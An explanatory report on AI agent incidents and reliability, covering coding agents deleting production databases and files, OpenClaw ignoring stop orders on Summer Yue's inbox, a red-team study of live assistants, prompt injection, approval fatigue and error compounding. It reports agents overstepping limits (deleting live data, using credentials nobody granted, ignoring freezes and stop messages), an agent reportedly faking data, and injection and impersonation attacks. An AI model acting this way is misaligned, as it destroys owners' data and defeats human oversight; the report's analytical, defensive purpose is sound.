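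The deletion took 103 seconds, or roughly 540 files a second. Even a developer watching the screen would have struggled to stop it in time. Git, the program that records a project's history, couldn't restore the files because the script had also deleted Git's stored data. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents were gone from that machine.

Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reported that the Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, many about the lack of a remote backup. The post has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted the files.

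Tom's Hardware had published similar stories a month earlier. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the folder with all of a user's personal files for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss during an experiment meant to make deletion safer.

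### What the cases share

No user in the main cases asked the agent to delete live data. Lemkin had forbidden changes, and the other users had given their agents ordinary maintenance or coding work. None of the agents had to break through a security barrier, although the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

In most cases, the agent was wrong about what its command would affect. It treated a live database as a scratch copy, or moved files into a folder that didn't exist. People make similar mistakes, such as entering the wrong database address when tired. The Replit case fits this pattern less well. The agent's commands reached real records because the database was shared, but that doesn't explain why it ran destructive commands during a freeze.

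Recovery depended on whether a usable copy had survived. Railway had one at another site, and Replit's rollback still worked. But the Claude Code developer's project history was in the folder the script was deleting. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's permissions don't let it destroy the backup too.

Paying for a stronger model didn't prevent the losses. Crane stressed that he was using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules, because he expected people to say he should have bought a better one. Opus 5, a later model, also emptied a database. Such accidents therefore aren't limited to cheap or outdated models, but these cases don't show whether better models have fewer of them.

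### What the cases can't show

The cases show that these accidents can happen, but not how often. Suppose agents deleted live data ten times in a year and every case made the news. The rate would be one in 10,000 if agents had completed 100,000 runs with that kind of access, and one in a million if they had completed ten million, but the news coverage would look the same. People rarely write about an agent that updated a database without incident, and none of these reports gives the number of such runs.

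The number of accidents could also be much higher than the number reported. A company whose agent destroys customer data has good reasons to fix the problem quietly. The public cases come from people willing to describe an embarrassing loss. Lemkin was already posting daily about his project. Crane wanted publicity, invited reporters to contact him and warned that more companies would suffer "unless this gets airtime". The agents' dramatic apologies probably helped these stories spread.

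Some reports may describe deletions that never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer wrote that Railway's agent had erased a damaged volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so the system had never applied them. The reply was an automated reading of two screenshots, but it is still a good reason to check the database before counting a case. Outsiders can check little about the case of the 48,218 files because the Reddit post describing it was deleted.

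Details also change as stories spread. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the PocketOS agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", which would mean it botched an assigned job. Crane's post contains no such command. It describes an agent that chose to delete something nobody had mentioned, which is a more worrying failure.

Incident databases can preserve these errors. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry on Replit, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, lists "permanent data loss" even though the records were recovered. Anyone counting permanent losses from such entries would get the wrong total and would struggle to spot the error without reading the original accounts.

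It is hard to tell from these cases whether agents are getting safer. More reports in 2026 could mean newer models make more mistakes, but they could equally mean more people use agents or give them wider access. The reports also don't compare agents with people. Engineers delete production databases by accident too, so a company choosing between them would need to know how often each does so with the same work and permissions.

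## What happened when assistants were given inboxes and computers?

A coding agent usually works on one project while a developer is nearby, and the project often has tests, a saved history and a staging copy. A personal assistant agent has far fewer safeguards. OpenClaw, the best-known example, keeps running while its owner sleeps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness runs the model every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. The owner can also schedule jobs such as a morning briefing. Anyone who knows the owner's address can get text to the agent by email. The agent replies from a real account, and most people have neither a test copy of their inbox nor a backup.

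### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue was more careful than most users. She directs work at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. She tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison quoted on February 23, 2026.

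The agent started deleting mail anyway. Yue's screenshot shows a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked from her phone what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

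Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt. The command in the screenshot refers to the trash, where most mail services keep messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some or all of the emails.

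Yue blamed compaction, which condenses long conversations and is also used by Codex. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* explains that a model summarises the older messages, while the recent ones stay word for word. The full conversation remains on disk, but the model works from the shortened version.

This puts a rule that the user gave at the start at risk. Yue gave her instruction before a large amount of text from her inbox arrived, so it was among the older messages when compaction began. A summary could be accurate and still omit the instruction to wait for permission, as in "The user wants help clearing a large inbox. Many old newsletters could go."

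Compaction also explains why weeks of testing gave Yue false confidence. The agent had worked well on her test inbox, presumably because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, but she wrote that her real inbox was "too huge". A test copy has to be about as large as the original to reveal this kind of failure.

Long-running agents commonly use this technique. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes it in Inspect, its software for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect's default is to shorten the conversation when it fills 90 percent of the available space, and Inspect can warn the model to save important notes first. OpenClaw had a similar reminder in February 2026, but a reminder only helps if the model recognises which sentence will matter later.

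Yue's explanation is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis and it is incomplete. Even without the ban on acting, the agent still had a request to *suggest* deletions, which should have produced a list. Another user asked whether she had standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue answered that she had already deleted all she could find, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

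Compaction doesn't explain the ignored stop messages either. Yue's messages had presumably gone to the model as ordinary text, with no guarantee that it would obey them. Within days, version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that make the harness halt a run, and its notes gave "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases appear in her screenshot. The harness still requires the stop phrase to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my mail" might not work.

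### When strangers can write to the agent

Nobody attacked Yue's agent, but an agent that can lose an instruction from its prompt can also follow other text in the prompt instead. When an agent reads an inbox, much of that text comes from strangers, and one of them may work out what to write to make it disregard its owner. This makes it hard to treat an assistant's reliability and its security as separate problems.

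Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that prompt injection exploits language models' readiness to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. His trifecta is private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. A developer might accidentally combine the three by connecting several tools, but a mail assistant gets them all from one account, because the inbox holds private messages, strangers can add to it, and the agent can send mail.

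Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks". That rate would be good against accidents, but an attacker can reword a blocked message and try again. If each message had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. He therefore advises users to avoid the combination. The easiest part to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out, and companies have fixed many such flaws by blocking it. Users who connect tools from different suppliers can't count on any one company to block it.

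The trifecta describes theft, so breaking it up doesn't prevent other harms. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete an inbox, either in response to a stranger's message or, as with Yue, without one.

Security writers were alarmed both by the model inside OpenClaw and by how people were installing it. In March 2026, Krebs on Security reported that the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly had found, with a cursory search, hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. An intruder could read months of private messages and change what the owner saw, for example by hiding messages. Exposing a control panel is an old security mistake that even a perfectly reliable model wouldn't fix.

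The same article describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, in which it did matter that the model was easy to fool. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report that an AI tool read automatically. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker published a malicious update that installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

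Marcus had told people who care about their privacy not to use OpenClaw. O'Reilly was more resigned. He wrote that "the robot butlers are useful, they're not going away," and thought the question was whether security could adapt quickly enough.

### Twenty researchers try to break live assistants

*Agents of Chaos* offers better evidence than anecdotes do of how assistants behave when strangers can talk to them. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The six named agents had persistent memory, unrestricted shell access and access to the chat service Discord, and they managed email accounts. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

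The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. In one, a researcher named Natalie gave an agent called Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole mail setup. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, and its owner, Chris, had to reinstall the software. The email with the secret was still on the email provider's server.

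Ash asked before taking a drastic step, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over Chris's mail. Yue's agent didn't ask anyone. An instruction to "confirm before acting" can fail in either way, and a user who worries only that the agent will forget to ask may overlook the risk that it will accept confirmation from someone else.

Some agents gave away private information. One refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when he asked for the full email. The same researcher, claiming to be in a hurry, got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him.

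When an impostor changed their display name to Chris's in an existing chat, Ash also recognised them, because the account's underlying ID hadn't changed. When the same person opened a new private chat, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. It then followed orders to delete its own memory files and give the impostor administrative access. As in Yue's case, the text that the model was working from didn't include the earlier warning.

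Some failures were less dramatic. Researchers told two agents to reply to each other's messages, but nobody told them when to stop. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. That is roughly the length of a short novel, so the bill was probably modest.

The agents resisted manipulation in five other tests. They refused to forge a sender's address or tamper with stored emails, and they detected malicious instructions hidden in an encoded message and an image. Two agents also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The email was false, but the agents checked it by asking the Discord account that it described as stolen, so a real impostor could have reassured them.

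Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not estimating how often assistants fail, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. So the eleven failures and five successful defences don't show that agents fail about two-thirds of the time.

The setup also made trouble more likely. The researchers had deliberately given the agents very broad permissions, and OpenClaw was still so buggy that scheduled tasks often didn't run. People prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely took the initiative even when told to, which is some evidence that not every assistant is trying to act on its own.

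The researchers think better engineering could fix some of the failures. Storing the owner's permanent Discord ID, for example, would make impersonation there harder. They consider prompt injection more fundamental because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. Checking a sender's ID can confirm that a document came from a trusted person, but not whether it contains somebody else's instructions.

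Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, as security writers recommend. This kept it away from the researchers' personal computers but couldn't protect the mail, which the agents needed to access for their work. Willison runs OpenClaw inside Docker, software that separates a program from the rest of the computer. This is a sensible way to protect his files, but it can't protect any account he connects.

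### What users gain, and what developers changed

People accept these risks because a working assistant can handle a whole errand for them. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that an agent had arranged a time by email for his dry cleaning to be picked up, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and notified him afterwards. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis said he woke up to find that his agent had organised files, drafted three project plans and booked travel.

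These are testimonials, and people are more likely to share an impressive success than an ordinary disappointment. Still, the dry-cleaning errand shows why Willison's advice is hard to follow. The agent needed to see a private camera feed, read emails from an outsider and send replies. If it had lacked any of these permissions, Greenstein would have had to do part of the job.

He would let an agent scan LinkedIn messages overnight but probably wouldn't let it answer customer feedback, and he said OpenClaw "shouldn't feel safe for most people". Supervising an agent also takes up some of the time it saves. Goldman found early users checking logs and stepping in before things went wrong.

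OpenClaw's developers have changed several defaults. Since version 2026.2.24, the regular background checks now send messages only if the owner turns this on. A new security warning appears when several people seem able to write to a personal assistant. OpenClaw recommends that owners who want such a setup use a sandbox, offer fewer tools and keep personal accounts off the machine. Following this advice would have prevented some of the leaks in *Agents of Chaos*.

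The current compaction system also reserves space for the user's older requests and corrections when it prepares a summary. New installations check the summary's quality by default. These changes address the problem Yue described, though the documentation doesn't date them. If summaries keep failing the checks, the system uses the best one it has. OpenClaw calls this fallback "deliberately lossy" and warns that older details and pending requests may disappear from the model's context.

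Larger companies have added protections to their agents. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the ways ChatGPT can send data out. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, liked that fixed rules enforce the limits, so a malicious message can't override them. But the mode is optional, and he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

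In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. It replaces many approval prompts with an automated check. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent refused a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. An outside firm that Anthropic commissioned made 720 prompt injection attempts against three models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

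That is much better than the 95 percent protection Willison had dismissed a year earlier, although he wants more independent confirmation. Even if the 720 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent. The test covered a coding agent, and an assistant with a public email address may face far more attempts, from people who can change their approach after each failure.

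## Was the agent at fault, or the access it was given?

When an agent destroys live data, some people blame the operator, the person or company that set it up. They argue that no competent team would give a junior employee or a script an unrestricted token, or keep its recent backups where the same command could delete them. Others reply that companies sell agents to people who have no way of knowing about these precautions, and that software that searches for credentials and acts on a guess is a new kind of hazard. The PocketOS deletion is a good test of both views because the company's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published detailed accounts.

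### Who could have prevented the PocketOS deletion?

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* blames the operator, PocketOS. The company left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and missed a documented warning that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. It must once have kept backups elsewhere, since it restored one from three months earlier, but it had stopped making them. The article compares an agent to a table saw, which can cut off fingers but is safe when used carefully.

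Much of this criticism is fair. Crane runs a software company that has had some of its customers for five years, so he could have understood the warning about backups even if it was, as he put it, "buried" in the documentation. Inexperience is a better excuse for Jason Lemkin, since Replit gave him no separate test database to choose.

Fault is harder to assign for the token. Crane wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known that a token for managing web domains could delete volumes. Railway answered that narrower tokens existed, but The Daily WTF tried creating one and found that even the narrowest could do anything within one environment, such as production. A token for changing production domains could therefore still delete the production database. PocketOS should have stored the token more safely, but Railway apparently offered no ordinary token that could only manage domains.

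The comparison with a junior employee or a script is also imperfect. A script with the wrong password stops with an error, and a new employee would probably ask a colleague. This agent searched the files for another token and used it to delete something nobody had mentioned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's own incident log, in which an agent met a login error and began searching systematically through settings files for other tokens. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have been both overeager and mistaken about what its action would affect.

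Security experts drew different lessons in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*. Aaron Rose of Check Point called an agent "a new kind of identity" that needs its own account, minimal permissions and a live record of its actions. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the case "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Both work for companies that sell security products. Giving the agent its own account, as Rose suggested, would not have been enough without also blocking its access to the file containing the token, because a token works for anyone who holds it.

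Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools. He thinks people should be able to delegate database work to an agent without losing everything. The post appeared on the blog of Prisma, whose comparison command emptied a developer's 22 live tables, so he has some reason to know about the problem, but it was also part of a series about a new Prisma product.

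At PocketOS, a routine job led to a deletion because of how the agent behaved, but the deletion reached production and left rental firms without their bookings because of the access the agent had. A company can address the access immediately, by moving a token or adding a backup, but it can do little about how a model behaves after a login error.

### What happened with Amazon's Kiro?

Amazon had a similar argument with the press over Kiro, its coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

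Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon had received no customer inquiries about it. The company said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with a manual action.

The two accounts are compatible on most points. Amazon confirmed the interruption and didn't deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. The accounts differ on what counts as the cause. Any tool with those permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an ordinary script would do so only if somebody had written that step into it. If the newspaper's sources are right,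 Kiro chose the step itself. The sources are anonymous, though, and Amazon hasn't published its internal review, so outsiders can't check whether an engineer saw the plan and approved it.

Amazon also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then told GeekWire the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company had the problem.

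In March, Amazon published another correction, about outages on its shopping site. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and again blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* reports that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from outdated documentation. Fortune (2026) added that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that CNBC reported this reference was later deleted. Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of pushing its staff to use AI and then blaming them when it went wrong. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error".

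After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This is sensible whichever account is right, because a second engineer could stop a bad deletion proposed by a person or an agent.

### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

Crane concluded more broadly that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A safety rule in the prompt, like an instruction not to touch production, works only if the model follows it, whereas a barrier in code can block the action even if the model ignores the rule.

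Written rules also have gaps. The Cursor rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so read literally, the rule didn't cover it. Another of the agent's rules, a ban on guessing, was broad enough to cover the deletion, but no program can tell from a command whether the model was guessing.

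Barriers can fail too. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Cursor's engineers can fix a bug like that for everyone, but they have no equivalent fix for a model that follows a written rule only most of the time.

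### What do the remedies leave open?

Replit separated its development and live databases after Lemkin's loss. But PocketOS already had a staging environment, and its agent still reached production with a token that worked everywhere. Separate environments protect production only if each has its own credentials and the agent can't read the production ones.

Narrow tokens limit the damage from a wrong command. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, which sungkhum started after reading Crane's post, Railway customers asked for finer control over what a token can do. Railway promotes a newer connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS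 agent wrote its own request to Railway's API, and another agent could do the same if it found an old token. Even a perfectly narrow token allows mistakes within its scope, so an agent with permission to edit bookings can still edit them wrongly.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions through its API would have saved PocketOS a terrible weekend, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon, and a small firm might not look until Monday. The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. If an agent empties the tables inside a database, as happened with Prisma's command, Railway has nothing to undelete because the volume is still there.

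Independent backups cover that case, provided the agent has no credentials for them. Railway now also delays deleting its own backups, but a copy with another company would also survive a mistake by Railway. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose almost a day of bookings.

Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would be easy for an agent that already knows the name. His others, a text message or an email, would work better as long as the agent can't read the owner's messages. The Daily WTF was sceptical because most cloud companies treat a valid credential as enough proof of intent. That was a reasonable assumption when the holder was an engineer or a script an engineer had written. Railway now says its customers have a much wider range of experience than the platform was designed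 for.

### Do people read approval prompts?

People tend to stop reading approval prompts when there are too many. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions to see how much freedom users give its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

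Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concluded that people shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be right, but a user who approves each step has less need to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that experienced users still leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. The experienced group also excludes people who tried the agent and gave up, who may have been less trusting from the start.

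Anthropic reported that on the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns overall, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Both findings could be right, since the studies cover different users and divide up the work differently, but the second is a reason not to count on the agent to ask.

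Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Users weren't necessarily being careless, because if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of them.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Testers blocked it about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study and used it to justify a change to its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer guarding a real database might do better. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain by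 low stakes alone, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

Many users no longer see the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 43 percent of active command-line users have rules that automatically allow things such as any Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

The approval process was partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the file. Because the study only covers reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval works without causing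 any.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Users get more information when they review a file edit or a whole plan, and they seem to pay more attention. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may reject a plan only because they want a different design, but they have still read it.

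### When does approval count as oversight?

A person who clicks "yes" without reading has authorised the action but hasn't checked it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than company policy states. It proposes checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A company can also plant a wrong proposal among the real ones, with software blocking the planted action, and see whether anyone objects. The testers in Anthropic's experiment would have failed this check.

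*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and found that such oversight can shift responsibility onto whoever clicked "confirm". An agent's vendor could point to that click to blame a loss on the user, even if the prompt showed an unreadable command and was the sixtieth that day.

Anthropic's alternative is for people to be able to intervene when it matters. This works when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong design, because the user can stop it and lose only that time. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left little time to intervene. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, and the automated reviewer in auto mode is one way to provide it. In Anthropic's March test, however, that reviewer missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17 percent). In these cases,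 it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

If the harness asked for approval only before irreversible actions, there might be few enough prompts for people to read each one properly. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, or one in every 125. That figure depends on Claude's classification, though, and the harness would have to recognise an irreversible action before running it. Prisma's comparison command would probably have passed as harmless. For commands like that, the user has to rely on a token that can't reach production or a backup that the agent can't delete.

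## Do small errors add up to near-certain failure?

Critics often use a simple formula to show how fast an agent's risk of failure grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the task has n steps, and a single wrong step ruins it. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, the chance of finishing the task is p^n.

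| Per-step success rate | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Step at which the chance falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Patronus AI, which sells tools for testing AI models, used this arithmetic to warn that an agent with a 1 percent error rate per step has a 63 percent chance of failing by step 100. Debnath, a practitioner interviewed by the IEEE Computer Society about why impressive demos fail in production, gave the example of a 10 percent error rate per step, which makes a seven-step workflow only 48 percent reliable. Both calculations use assumed error rates, so they aren't evidence about any particular agent.

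The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that a 1 percent error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until the chance of a correct answer is random. Lazzaro repeated the remark as a description of unreliable agents. Under the formula, the chance of 5,000 correct steps is less than one in a billion billion, which is much worse than "random". ITPro quotes Hassabis as saying "50-100 steps" instead, which fits the arithmetic far better.

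In the ITPro version, the 1 percent error is in a "world model", which simulates the real world so that an AI system can plan ahead. An error in a simulated plan can go uncorrected until somebody tries the plan. An agent that uses tools gets a result after every action, so it has a chance to discover its mistake. The formula therefore suits Hassabis's example better than it suits most agents. By May 2026 he was more positive about agents, and Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity* quotes him as saying that "agents are starting to work".

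### Why optimists use the same formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how long a task an agent can handle. If the agent has to succeed with probability s, the longest task is about ln s / ln p steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. At a per-step success rate of 99 percent, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and raising the rate to 99.9 percent increases that length to 693 steps.

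Because errors compound, small improvements in per-step reliability are very valuable. Going from 98 to 99 percent per step doubles the length of task an agent has a 50 percent chance of finishing, from about 35 steps to 69. The next doubling takes only half a percentage point, and the one after that a quarter. On a test made of short questions, progress would seem to slow, even though the length of task the agent could manage was doubling each time.

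The answer also depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent with a 99 percent chance of success at each step can manage 69 steps if half its runs may fail, 22 if it must succeed 80 percent of the time, and only one if it must succeed 99 percent of the time. An investor may reasonably care about the 69-step figure, since it shows how fast the technology is improving, but a company deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds unattended should care about the one-step figure.

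Sinha and colleagues assumed that the per-step success rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. They then tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

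Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy fell on later steps. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models had made mistakes earlier. When the researchers replaced earlier answers with wrong ones, the models, including very large ones, made more errors later.

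For these models, p^n overestimates the chance of success, because p falls as errors accumulate. However, the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that training them for success on the task made them less likely to continue patterns in the conversation.

In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Taken at face value, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. But an agent's per-step success rate depends on the kind of work, so it would be a mistake to use that error rate for an agent that manages a database. Looking up and adding numbers involves no ambiguous instructions and no choice between thousands of possible actions.

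### Do agents have a half-life?

For most real tasks, nobody can say exactly what counts as a step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, avoids the problem by measuring how long skilled people need for each task. Most of the tasks are in software. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

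In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, so an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, measured by how long the work would take a human. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50 percent horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one task would have a 25 percent chance of finishing a task twice as long.

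The model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon will be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published its first results, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Requiring higher success rates would shorten the horizon much further, to about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon at 99 percent and about a seven-hundredth at 99.9 percent. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so each extra "nine" of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, would arrive about two years after the last. If horizons doubled every four months, the gap would be about 13 months. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the optimists about how long each such cut takes, and these estimates are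 one possible answer, but only if the model holds at such high success rates.

Ord's model didn't fit Claude Opus 4.5 nearly as well. On its older set of tasks, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, where Ord's model predicts about 93 minutes. For tasks that take a person 27 minutes, the model predicts a 6 percent failure rate, while METR's estimate is 20 percent.

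One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. If a tester pools the results, the 50 percent horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80 percent horizon about 20, a ratio of only 0.21. The agent fails early on many of the hard tasks, while the easy ones keep the average success rate up for hours. Ord anticipated this effect in a footnote.

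The curve-fitting may also contribute. METR estimates both horizons from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. When a test has few long tasks, the curve is quite uncertain, and so is the ratio between the horizons. This one model's result is therefore not enough to conclude that newer agents are becoming less dependable on short tasks.

The mismatch matters to anyone who uses a 50 percent horizon to decide what to delegate. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For a 16-hour horizon, Ord's ratio gives an 80 percent horizon of about five hours, while the ratio METR found for Opus 4.5 gives an hour and a half. Even on Ord's more generous model, the agent would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person less than 15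 minutes.

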